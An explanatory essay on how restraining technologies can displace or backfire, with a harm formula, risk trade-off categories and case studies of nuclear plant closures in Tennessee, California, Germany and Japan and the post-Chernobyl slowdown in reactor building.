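# Unintended consequences of restraining technologies

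## What counts as restraint, displacement and backfire

Suppose a town bans wood-burning stoves to clean up its air. Some households switch to electric heating and stop producing smoke. Others buy paraffin heaters, which pollute the air indoors, and a few sell their old stoves to people in the next town. The air over the first town is cleaner, but whether people in the area are healthier depends on how many households made each choice and how harmful paraffin fumes are compared with wood smoke.

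Governments, firms and scientists have decided to restrain nuclear reactors, lines of biological research, weapons, computer chips and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Critics often object that restraint will only move the danger elsewhere, and sometimes it does. Judging whether that happened, and whether it made the decision a mistake, requires a few definitions, a one-line calculation and careful thought about what would have happened without the restraint.

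*Restraint* here means a deliberate decision to ban, pause, limit, defund or withhold a technology. A ban forbids people to make, sell or use it. A moratorium does the same for a time, usually until a question about safety has been answered. A funding limit withdraws public money but leaves the work legal. A licensing delay holds back permission to build or sell, and an export control legally limits selling or sending a technology to foreign buyers. Voluntary abstention is a decision by people who could pursue a technology not to do so, whether they agree among themselves or decide alone. Restraint must be deliberate, so a technology that nobody buys because it costs too much doesn't count. Licensing delays are a borderline case because the builder may not be able to tell whether a delay is deliberate. They count as restraint if the regulator is holding up a design to examine it, but not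 if the regulator is merely short of staff.

*Displacement* occurs when a restrained activity, or its risk, reappears in another form, in another place or among other people. The paraffin heaters are displacement, and so are the stoves in the next town. A *side effect* is any other unwanted result, such as the stove fitter's lost income, which is a cost even if nobody burns anything again. *Backfire* is displacement harmful enough to make total harm higher than it would have been without the restraint.

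A rule that has a bad consequence has not necessarily made things worse overall, though people easily confuse the two. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Jonathan Wiener cites US government figures on airbags. By early 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, though the margin was much smaller on the passenger side. The government was requiring a technology here, not restraining one, but the same comparison of lives saved and lost applies.

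### Unintended and unforeseen effects

An unintended effect is one that nobody wanted, which is different from an unforeseen effect, one that nobody expected. A doctor who prescribes a drug with nausea on the label foresees the nausea without intending it. A government can likewise ban a product while fully expecting a fifth of the trade to go underground, because it judges the ban worthwhile anyway, so displacement alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

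The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how people fail to foresee, in a 1936 essay called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton listed five causes:

- **Ignorance.** Nobody can anticipate everything, and the replacement for a banned thing is often the less familiar of the two. Chris Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), passes on the case of the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives might have been no safer and had received less study.
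- **Error.** People misread the problem, or repeat a habit that worked last time on a case where it does not apply.
- **Immediate interest.** They want the first result so badly that they do not look at the later ones.
- **Basic values.** A person's principles may require or forbid an act whatever follows from it. A scientist who thinks an experiment wrong in itself will refuse to do it even if a rival is certain to.
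- **Self-defeating prediction.** A forecast changes what people do, and so fails to come true.

The last item on Merton's list, the self-defeating prediction, makes it hard to judge old warnings about displacement. If officials are warned that a trade will move abroad and close the route before it can, the trade stays put and the warning looks like scaremongering. Merton did not think his list justified a blanket verdict for or against planning.

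### The arithmetic of backfire

Let a restraint remove R units of an activity, each of which would have done harm h. A share d of those units (the *displacement rate*) reappears elsewhere, and each unit that reappears does harm k. Then

net harm avoided = R(h − dk)

and the restraint backfires when dk is greater than h.

Suppose the town removes 100 stoves, each doing 2 units of harm a year, and the council hopes to avoid all 200 units. Sixty of the hundred households switch to paraffin heaters, so d is 0.6. If each heater does 3 units of harm (k = 3), the heaters add 180 units and the ban avoids only 20. If each does 4 units, the heaters add 240 and the ban increases total harm by 40. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore turns a small success into a backfire, and in most real cases nobody knows k that precisely.

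Backfire is still a demanding condition. When a tenth of the activity reappears, the displaced part has to be more than ten times as harmful as the original before total harm goes up. When half reappears it has to be more than twice as harmful. Only as d gets close to 1 does a slightly worse substitute do the job: at 0.9, anything more than a ninth worse is enough. Nor does a high displacement rate amount to backfire by itself. If every household moves to a heater half as harmful as a stove, d is 1 and the ban has achieved half of what the council wanted. (The rate can also go above 1, if the neighbours take up the activity on a bigger scale than the first town ever did.)

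The formula is crude in at least two ways. It needs h and k in the same units, but there is no agreed way to weigh a damaged lung against a house fire. It also leaves out side effects, both good and bad. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argue that people who study the hidden harms of regulation count the bad side effects and ignore the good ones, which consistently biases their conclusions against regulation. In one of their counterexamples, regulators limited carbon monoxide in car exhaust to reduce air pollution, and the limit also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from breathing exhaust gas. A fuller formula would be R(h − dk) − s + b, where s is the unwanted side effects and b is the welcome ones.

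### What delay is worth

Displacement takes time, which the formula as it stands leaves out. Suppose heaters replace all 100 stoves (d = 1), but only after two years, because they take that long to reach the shops. The town avoids 200 units of harm a year for those two years, or 400 in total. If the heaters are exactly as harmful as the stoves, the town gains nothing more from the third year on, but it keeps the early gain. If the heaters are somewhat worse, at 2.5 units each, every later year adds 50 units of harm, which uses up the early gain in eight years. Someone who looks at the town in year five will find more harm per year than before the ban and may well call it a backfire, even though the total harm since the ban is still lower than it would have been without it.

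A delay can also change k, because in two years somebody may invent a cleaner heater or the council may write a rule on ventilation. What comes back would then be less harmful than what would have come back at once.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described a dilemma. People cannot easily predict what a technology will do until it is widely used, and by then it is so entrenched that changing it is difficult and expensive. A pause therefore keeps the technology controllable, but people may learn very little in the meantime if the way to learn about the technology is to use it.

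### Four kinds of risk trade-off

The formula lumps together everything that reappears. In their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger that the policy itself causes a *countervailing risk*. They distinguished four kinds of trade-off by whether the countervailing risk is the same type of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The examples below come from Rascoff and Revesz and from Sovacool's *The low‐carbon risk society* (2024).

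| Kind | Type of harm | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamates, a family of sweeteners linked to cancer, sends consumers to saccharin, also linked to cancer. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Taking the preservative sodium nitrite out of food lowers the risk of cancer and raises the risk of botulism. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A factory cleans up its chimney by turning the pollutants into waste, which goes to a landfill beside other people's homes. |
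| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Closing the factory protects the neighbours' lungs and costs the workers their jobs. |

Not all of these are displacement in the sense used here. The lost jobs are a side effect, since neither the pollution nor its risk has moved elsewhere. The grid is useful for showing which risks an agency is likely to overlook. An agency responsible for cancer risks will probably notice a second carcinogen, but is less likely to notice botulism, and even less likely to notice unemployment. Wiener blames much of the problem on this fragmentation of responsibility, in which one agency tries to reduce its own target risk and creates a countervailing risk that another agency is responsible for.

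The grid does not show how often these outcomes occur or how severe they are. Sovacool collected 75 published examples and found 19 offsets, 25 substitutions, 14 transfers and 17 transformations, but chose them for variety and not as a representative sample. The list includes both the prohibition of drugs and alcohol (countervailing risk: crime) and their legalisation (countervailing risk: addiction), which cannot both be backfires in the same place at the same time. Inclusion on the list means that a policy had a drawback, as nearly every policy does. Whipple, who thought that bans often led people to more hazardous alternatives, also wrote that "no one knows how prevalent such cases are", and that many, if not most, safety measures work without any conspicuous shift of risk.

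### Compared with what?

Every quantity in the formula except R depends on a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the restraint. "Harm avoided", for example, means harm that would have occurred without it. Anyone can count the 19 drivers whom airbags killed, but the 1,500 saved are an estimate, because nobody can identify a person who would otherwise have died. Without a counterfactual, any claim that a restraint succeeded or backfired is a guess.

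Comparing conditions before and after a restraint does not by itself show what the restraint caused. As Wiener points out about medicine, a patient who gets worse after treatment has not necessarily got worse because of it, since sicker patients are more fragile and also receive the riskier treatments. Similarly, governments tend to restrain a technology when trouble is already growing, so the trouble may keep growing for a while afterwards, whatever effect the restraint has.

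Displaced harm also has to be compared with what would have happened without the policy. Asbestos removal exposes workers to danger, as its critics say, but those workers would otherwise have had some other job, quite possibly a dangerous one. Wiener notes that the policy adds only the difference in risk between the two jobs, and gives this as one reason to think some claims of risk trade-offs are exaggerated.

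*Difference-in-differences* is a common way to build a counterfactual. It compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose the town with the stove ban had 200 hospital admissions for breathing trouble in the year before the ban and 150 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of 50 to the ban. But admissions in a similar town with no ban fell from 200 to 180 over the same period because the winter was mild. Subtracting that drop of 20 from the first town's 50 gives an estimated effect of 30 fewer admissions.

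The method assumes that, without the ban, the two towns would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the towns had changed by similar amounts for some years before the ban. If they had, that is good evidence for the assumption, but not proof.

Displacement can distort the comparison if the displaced activity reaches the comparison group. Suppose the old stoves went to the second town and caused 10 of its 180 admissions. Without them, its admissions would have fallen to 170, so the mild winter accounted for a drop of 30, not 20. The ban therefore prevented 20 admissions at home but added 10 in the second town, a net reduction of 10. The study reports a reduction of 30 because the extra admissions in the second town make the natural decline look smaller and the ban's effect look larger. A sound study of displacement needs a comparison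 group that the displaced activity cannot reach, and a separate measurement of the places it can reach.

When a restraint covers a whole country, or the world, there may be no comparison group. Wiener thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, but concedes in a footnote that this is hard to test, because those decades would have to be compared with an entire history under different rules.

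### Hirschman's warning

Arguments about backfire were common long before anyone had data for them. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) identified the same three objections to the French Revolution, the spread of the vote and the welfare state. The *perversity* thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim. The *futility* thesis is that it will change nothing fundamental. The *jeopardy* thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, more precious achievement. Hirschman saw the same argument in Edward Bulwer-Lytton's 1833 description of the English Poor Laws as the "arch-creator of distress" and in Charles Murray's 1984 claim about American welfare that "we tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead".

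On this account, the perversity argument appeals to critics because it lets them endorse a popular goal while opposing the policy. It also needs very little evidence. If a government caps the price of bread, anyone who knows basic economics can explain how flour will go to other uses and loaves to the black market, until the average price of bread rises. But Hirschman comments that "there is actually nothing certain about such perverse effects". The example shows only that they are possible, which is often enough in a debate. Hirschman observes that people out of power, on the left as well as the right, use these arguments against whoever is in power.

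In the formula's terms, perversity is the claim that dk is greater than h, futility is the claim that the two are about equal, and jeopardy is a claim about s, the side effects. Perversity and futility cannot both be true of the same restraint, and Hirschman notes that different critics generally make the two claims. Both appeared in the American argument over gun control, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Opponents held that restrictions would increase violence and also that they would have essentially no effect.

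Hirschman's perversity is also narrower than backfire, because it requires a reform to worsen the same thing it was supposed to improve. If a ban on asbestos prevented cancers but left cars with worse brakes, and the extra crashes killed more people than those cancers would have, the ban would be a backfire but not a perverse effect, and cancer statistics alone would not reveal the harm.

A claim of backfire can still be true. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that the evidence sometimes supports the three theses, though they are often "evidence-free speculations". In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman advised weighing the dangers of inaction alongside those of action, and remembering that the worst is not always sure to happen.

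If a restraint has really backfired, it should be possible to find the displaced activity and connect it to the restraint, for example by finding the same buyers with a new product or the same researchers working elsewhere. The displaced activity should begin after the restraint starts or is announced, and be larger where the restraint was tighter. The size of the effect also has to be estimated, which requires both d and k. An estimate of d alone shows that activity moved, but not whether the move did more harm than the restraint prevented. The total must include the good side effects and the years of delay, and be compared with a counterfactual that the displacement has not contaminated.

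One American case shows what happens when someone does ask how large a backfire would be. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. Opponents pointed out that ozone also screens out ultraviolet light, so less of it could mean more cataracts and skin cancer. The mechanism was plausible, and a federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider it. According to Rascoff and Revesz, the agency answered in 2001 that the potential harm was negligible next to the health benefits of the new limit. Two economists, Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht, replied that the agency had given the scientific evidence too little weight and had not tried to update its risk assessments.

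## Closing nuclear plants and burning more coal

The effects of nuclear closures are easier to document than those in the ozone dispute, where nobody could point to an actual patient with an extra cataract. Power companies record what each plant produces, so researchers can look up which other plants produced more when a reactor stopped, and doctors know a good deal about how coal smoke affects people's health. But nobody knows how many accidents the closures prevented, and whether they were justified depends largely on that.

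### How a grid replaces a reactor

Most grids can store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce it at the moment people use it. Grid operators first call on the existing plants that can produce one more megawatt-hour at the lowest cost, regardless of what they cost to build. Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel, so they come first. Reactors need little fuel and come next, which is why they run day and night. Coal and gas plants have to buy fuel for every hour they run, and many of them stand idle until demand is high.

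Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts one evening. Wind turbines and dams supply 200, a reactor supplies 300, and coal and gas plants supply the other 500, with 400 more standing idle. If the reactor closes, the turbines can't make up the 300 because they are already generating all the power the wind allows. The idle coal and gas plants start up instead, and total coal and gas output rises from 500 to 800. Fossil fuels replace all of the lost nuclear power, so the displacement rate is 1.

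Replacing a closed reactor's output would take less coal and gas if the region had so much wind power that some was going to waste, because the grid could then use it. Customers might also use less electricity if the price rose. Over several years, companies can build new plants. But in the first months the replacement power comes mostly from coal or gas, depending on which plants are idle and which fuel is cheaper at the time.

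### Tennessee, 1985

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, began inspecting the others much more strictly. Over the following decade, several plants shut down for a year or more, including two owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility that ran the country's largest power system. TVA shut down all three reactors at Browns Ferry in March 1985 and both reactors at Sequoyah that August. Browns Ferry stayed shut for about five years and Sequoyah for just over three.

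*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014) compares the 18 months before the shutdown with the 18 months after. Eighteen months is long enough for two full pregnancies but too short to build a new coal plant, so TVA had to replace the power with plants it already owned. Its dams were no help because 1985 was one of the driest years on record. The two nuclear plants had been producing about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month, and coal plants appear to have replaced that output one for one. About a quarter of the extra coal power came from a single station, Paradise, in Kentucky. Cumberland contributed the next largest share, and some of the other coal plants hardly changed their output.

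Severnini used that unevenness to form a comparison group, since everyone in the sample lived in a county with a coal plant but only some of those plants had started burning more. In the county around Paradise, airborne particles rose from the 40s to the 50s in micrograms per cubic metre, still below the federal limit of 75. *Switch from nuclear to coal-fired power linked to low birth weight*, a climatechange.ie press report on the version Severnini published in 2017, gives the rise as 27 percent. Babies born in that county after the shutdown weighed about 134 grams less than the difference-in-differences comparison would predict, and were born about four days earlier. The average birth weight before the shutdown was 3,267 grams.

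The shift to coal is well established, but the figure of 134 grams is much less certain. It comes from one county, so anything else that affected mothers there between 1985 and 1987 could have contributed to it, and according to the press report Severnini did not specifically examine smoking. Around Cumberland, particle levels rose by a similar amount from a lower starting point, and birth weight did not measurably change. Severnini takes this as a sign that particles start to affect birth weight at around 50 micrograms, which is possible, but one county on each side of that threshold is weak evidence for it. The effect is also very large, at about 11 grams of birth weight for each extra microgram, while the pooled results of earlier medical studies, converted to the same units, imply between 2 and 4 grams. Those studies also link higher particle levels to lower birth weight, so some harm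 to infants is likely.

TVA's reactors had serious safety problems. Inspectors recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984 and fined TVA $413,000. TVA stopped the plant after trouble with the instruments that measured the water level in one reactor, and six months later the regulator judged TVA's improvement programme ineffective. At Sequoyah, TVA hired a contractor to check the plant before the official inspectors came. The contractor concluded that operators might be unable to shut the reactors down safely in an accident, and TVA closed the plant voluntarily.

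With a displacement rate of about 1, the shutdown backfired if a megawatt-hour from coal did more harm than one from these reactors in the condition they were in, not from a well-run reactor. Severnini's data cover electricity, pollution and births, so they measure only the harm from coal. The conclusion that rules aimed at one kind of plant "do not seem to protect public health" therefore goes further than the evidence. The closures were also temporary, so if the repairs made the reactors safer, that benefit lasted long after the extra coal burning had ended.

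### When gas takes over instead

The San Onofre plant in southern California had two reactors and produced about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, or 8 percent of the electricity generated in the state. On 31 January 2012 operators found a small leak in one of its steam generators. They shut that reactor at once, the other was already down for refuelling, and neither ran again. The plant closed because of an equipment failure and then a business decision, so it is hardly a case of restraint as defined here, but it is still useful because the grid responds the same way whatever the reason for a closure.

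Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, used how power plants operated before a nuclear plant closed to predict which would produce more afterward. Gas plants inside California replaced most of the lost power. Over the first twelve months, this added $350 million to the cost of generating power and 9 million tons to carbon dioxide emissions, which they value at almost $320 million.

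San Onofre stood between Los Angeles and San Diego, and power lines from the north of the state could not carry enough electricity to replace its output when demand was high. Plants in the south, some of them more expensive to run, then had to supply up to three quarters of the replacement power. *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown*, a separate analysis of the Californian market, estimates that the closure raised wholesale prices by $6 to $9 a megawatt-hour.

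Air pollution from gas power is far less deadly than air pollution from coal power. Medical researchers estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution causes 24.5 deaths for each terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours) of electricity from coal and 2.8 for gas. If those figures are roughly right for California, replacing San Onofre with gas caused about 45 deaths a year, and replacing it with coal would have caused about 390.

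Modellers have also simulated closing every reactor in the United States at once, including which power stations would take over and how their smoke would spread and react in the air. They found that coal, gas and oil plants would fill the gap, and that the extra fine particles and ozone would kill about 5,200 people in a year. On a grid with much more renewable power, the same closures would kill about 260. Closing coal plants at the same time as the reactors changed who breathed the pollution, but Black Americans had the highest relative exposure in every scenario.

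### Germany after Fukushima

Germany's closures were much larger, and their cause was political. In 2010 the country had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and the government had just postponed an earlier plan to close them all by 2022. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days the German government ordered eight reactors off the grid, and by May it had gone back to the 2022 deadline. The German reactors and the price of their power had not changed, so it is easier to attribute what followed to the decision.

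That result is still difficult to estimate because, at the same time, wind and solar capacity was growing fast, coal was getting cheaper, and companies were opening and closing fossil-fuelled plants for their own reasons. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of these changes with those of the nuclear closures. To deal with this, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) trained a computer model in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* to predict how much each power station would produce in any given hour.

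The researchers used a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees from samples of the data and combines their predictions. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017, along with data on electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the features of each plant. They also treated each border crossing as a power plant so that the model could predict imports. They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, first under actual conditions and then assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at 80 percent of capacity. For the second run, they subtracted the reactors' output from the demand that other plants had to meet, and the model predicted what those plants would have done. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures.

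The model predicts a plant's annual output well, explaining 93 percent of the variation in data held back from training. For hourly output, the figure is 61 percent. The model cannot produce ordinary margins of error, and it depends on the assumption that the closures changed nothing else, such as how many wind farms investors built. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed instead that the phase-out had prompted a good deal of new renewable capacity, their estimate of its total cost fell by about 15 percent.

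According to the model, Germany lost an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of it, net imports about a fifth, and gas about a sixth. The extra smoke killed around 1,100 people a year. In money, the working paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, made up as follows:

| Annual cost or benefit | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
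| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage from carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of producing electricity | 1.6 |
| Benefit from lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |

The version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The top of that range is only about $9 billion at 2017 exchange rates. Deschenes, a coauthor, says in the 2022 summary *Out of phase* that the later analysis used data up to 2019 and still found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

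The working paper's own checks show that its total depends heavily on the choice of pollution data and the value placed on a life. The researchers estimated deaths from the emissions that power stations report. When they instead used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They call the two results remarkably consistent, which seems generous. They also value each life at $7.9 million. Using the OECD's figure of $3 million for Germany reduces the total from about $12 billion to $6.4 billion. Either change alone would put the working paper's estimate inside the later range. Neither changes the direction of the result, but $12 billion and 1,100 deaths are at the high end of the estimates.

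Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the estimate covers only residents of Germany, although smoke from German coal plants also drifts into neighbouring countries.

### The last three reactors

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. They had produced just under 30 terawatt-hours in their final year. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports that renewable output rose by more than 30 terawatt-hours in the year after the closure, from 237 to nearly 270. Fossil-fuelled output fell from 210 to about 154 terawatt-hours, according to Energetski portal (2024). These changes look, at first, like the opposite of the pattern described so far. Fraunhofer ISE's *Status Quo* (2024), a press release from a German solar research institute, concludes that renewable energy replaced nuclear power.

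Suppose a region that needs 1,000 megawatts gains 300 megawatts of new wind power just as its reactor closes. In one sense the wind has replaced the reactor, because coal and gas stay at 500 megawatts. But if the reactor had stayed open, coal and gas would have dropped to 200. If the turbines were coming anyway, the closure added 300 megawatts of fossil power, and nobody would notice because total fossil generation did not rise.

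The year before the closure is also an unusual baseline, because Germany had brought extra coal plants into service during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Coal burning was likely to fall somewhat afterwards whether or not the reactors closed.

Imports also make it harder to say what replaced the reactors. In the first six months without nuclear power, Germany imported 22.4 terawatt-hours more than it exported. Fraunhofer ISE says the country switched from exporting to importing because coal and carbon permits were expensive and electricity was cheaper in neighboring countries. In the summer of 2023, pv magazine's *Germany’s power mix boasts more renewables, lower spot market prices* reported the institute as saying that lower consumption, fewer exports and more imports had made up for the reactors. The two explanations don't really conflict, because several things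 changed at once and the reactors need not have had a single replacement.

If the last three reactors had stayed open and all of their 30 terawatt-hours a year had displaced German coal, the *Lancet* figures imply that around 720 deaths a year would have been avoided. If they had displaced only gas, the number would have been around 80. To the extent that they displaced imported wind, water or nuclear power, it would have been close to zero. The true number is probably within that range, but nobody seems to have estimated it for the 2023 closures as Jarvis and colleagues did for the earlier ones.

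The most recent estimate for the whole phase-out is far larger. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it caused about 24,600 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and March 2026. The report was written for the campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, which both favour nuclear power. WePlanet's 2025 edition gave 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes. The report takes Germany's 2010 nuclear output of 133 terawatt-hours as its baseline and counts any shortfall in later years as lost output. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the loss until 2023, with a growing share for gas since then, and applies the *Lancet* death rates.

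For 2012 to 2017, this calculation gives about 1,100 deaths a year, the same as the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues. It is less plausible for later years. Nearly half of the lost output dates from 2022 or after, and for 2024 the calculation assumes that fossil fuels replaced the full 133 terawatt-hours. But all of Germany's fossil-fuelled plants together produced only about 154 terawatt-hours in the year after the last closure. For the estimate to hold, Germany with its reactors still running would have needed almost no coal or gas, even on windless winter evenings, and would have imported as much electricity as it did without them. More likely, the extra nuclear power would have replaced some imports, been exported, or discouraged some of the investment in wind and solar.

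The baseline is also generous, because it assumes that every reactor running in 2010 would have kept running until 2026. In one calculation, Jarvis and colleagues instead assume that the reactors would have closed in the same order but about ten years later than they did, with the oldest closing around 2021. The total of 24,600 deaths is therefore best read as an upper limit, though even half that number would be a great many.

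### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

The German closures raised wholesale electricity prices by about 4 percent, which Jarvis and colleagues treat as a financial cost. In Japan, the price rise seems to have killed people. After the Fukushima accident, all of the country's nuclear plants stopped operating, and power companies replaced their output by burning imported fossil fuels. This raised prices, so households used less electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that more people then died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

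These deaths are a side effect rather than displacement, and they also depend on heating policy. A government that closes its reactors might still avoid many of the deaths by subsidising winter heating for poor and elderly households.

Neidell and colleagues estimate that the higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did, and conclude that the decision to stop the reactors did more damage than the meltdown. This comparison is a poor test of the decision, because the accident had already happened and the shutdown could only prevent another one. The deaths from cold should be compared with the harm expected from running the remaining plants. That risk may have been well above the usual one for nuclear power, since the reactors were on an earthquake-prone coast and the regulator's safety rules were newly in doubt. It would have fallen once engineers had inspected and strengthened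 the plants, so it supports a short halt more than a long one.

### What the closures prevented

Most of these studies leave out the value of avoided accidents. Davis and Hausman compare the cost of the extra gas with the cost of running San Onofre, each about $350 million a year, and then add the cost of the carbon emissions. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues subtract nothing from their total for avoided accidents. They compare it with a worst-case estimate of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, but the toll of an old Soviet accident doesn't show how risky German reactors were.

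Jarvis and colleagues also count the costs of nuclear accidents and waste, which earlier research had estimated at a combined €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power. At $3 per megawatt-hour, closing the German reactors avoided $0.2 billion of these costs a year. At $30, far above the usual estimates, it avoided about $2 billion, still less than the cost of the added air pollution.

They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the closures would break even if Germany would otherwise have faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale. With the lower costs in the published version, the chance would have to be between one in ten and one in four.

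Those odds are hard to believe. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette that the world's reactors have a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors. If they were no more dangerous than average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was about 1 percent at most. The closures were therefore justified on expected costs only if an accident in Germany would have cost around ten times as much as Fukushima, or if the risk was around ten times as high as this estimate implies. An accident upwind of a large city could be worse than Fukushima, where much of the fallout blew out to sea, but ten times the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost would be more than Germany produces in a year.

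One could reject expected costs as the test. A nuclear accident can empty a whole region for decades, and a voter may reasonably fear that more than an equal amount of harm spread thinly over a population. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. But Jarvis and colleagues think it would take an extreme aversion to risk to justify the decision on those grounds. Deaths from air pollution are almost never attributed to a particular power station, and Jarvis and colleagues suspect that many people did not know how much harm coal smoke does.

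Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close reactors early than its prominence in the political debate suggests. Closing a reactor early prevents only the waste it would have produced in its remaining years. Germany still has to find somewhere to bury the waste its reactors produced from the 1960s onward.

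## The long slowdown in building reactors

When a reactor closes, other plants have to replace its power the same day, and hourly records show the change. A reactor that is never built leaves no such record, because existing coal plants go on burning as much as they did the year before. The harm, if any, is the additional smoke people breathe compared with what they would have breathed had the reactor been built.

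Forgone development is harder to measure than the closures in Germany and Tennessee, because researchers knew which of those reactors had stopped and what each had produced. For reactors that nobody built, researchers can only guess at even R, the amount of activity that restraint removes, and estimates of lives lost range from about one million to nearly ten million.

### Where 318 million life years come from

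The world's reactor fleet grew quickly until 1985 and slowly afterwards. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned for days. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, connect the two events in five steps:

1. Without Chernobyl, the number of reactors would have kept growing at its earlier pace.
2. The accident broke that growth, chiefly in democracies. Across 34 countries, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it. In the 15 democracies the drop was 0.696.
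3. Over 38 years this comes to 0.301 × 34 × 38, or 389 missing plants.
4. Fossil fuels supplied the electricity instead, and people breathed the smoke.
5. Each missing plant would have saved 816,058 years of life, which makes about 318 million in all.

To get the figure in step 5, Makarin and colleagues used satellite readings of haze from 2001 to 2020. They compared haze in the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after the plant started up, and found that it fell by about a fifth, excluding China. They converted haze into fine particles with a NASA formula, and particles into life expectancy with a University of Chicago index. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who admires the paper, thinks that index gives somewhat high estimates (*The Unseen Fallout*, Marginal Revolution, 2024).

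The result does look high. A plant the size of San Onofre that replaced only coal would prevent about 390 deaths a year at the *Lancet* rates. If each death shortens a life by ten years, the plant would need about two centuries to save 816,058 years of life. Even if coal were two and a half times as deadly, the plant would need more than 80 years.

The multiplication also seems to contain a mistake, because the 0.301 is measured in reactors but the life years are for a whole plant, which often has more than one reactor. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that the United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. At that ratio, 389 reactors make about 226 plants, and the total falls to around 185 million life years. However, 0.301 is the smallest drop that Makarin and colleagues report. Adding one variable, each country's wealth, raises it to 0.683, which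 would more than double R, to 882 missing reactors.

Makarin and colleagues warn twice that their estimates "should not be interpreted literally". They put no value on the meltdowns that might have happened at the reactors that were never built, because meltdowns are too rare and too varied, so they decline to say whether the slowdown did harm on balance. The omission is probably small if only deaths are counted. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) puts that accident's eventual death toll at up to 4,000 people. If each of them lost 40 years of life, the total would be 160,000 years, a fifth of what Makarin and colleagues estimate a single plant saves. A count of life years also leaves out evacuations and clean-up, which would add a great deal to the harm.

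The July 2024 draft is labeled "preliminary", and Makarin lists the paper under *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* with the note "major revision coming". But the US government's Economic Report of the President already mentions it.

### Growth had slowed before Chernobyl

The first step in the argument is the weakest. An average reactor takes about seven and a half years to go from first concrete to commercial operation, so a decision in 1986 not to build one would affect the number of working reactors around 1994. Makarin and colleagues find that growth in that number dropped immediately. Companies did abandon some half-built reactors, but most of such a sudden drop probably happened because companies had started fewer reactors in the late 1970s.

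Construction records also show that the slowdown began before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) shows that the capacity of reactors starting construction peaked in 1976, and the capacity entering service peaked in 1985. American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, and cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* Makarin and colleagues nonetheless attribute 173 unbuilt American reactors to Chernobyl, and with them 141 million of the lost life years.

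Growth can also stop because there is little other generation left to replace. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and went on to get around three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. A projection based on the 1970s trend does not account for this limit, so it would show France building more reactors.

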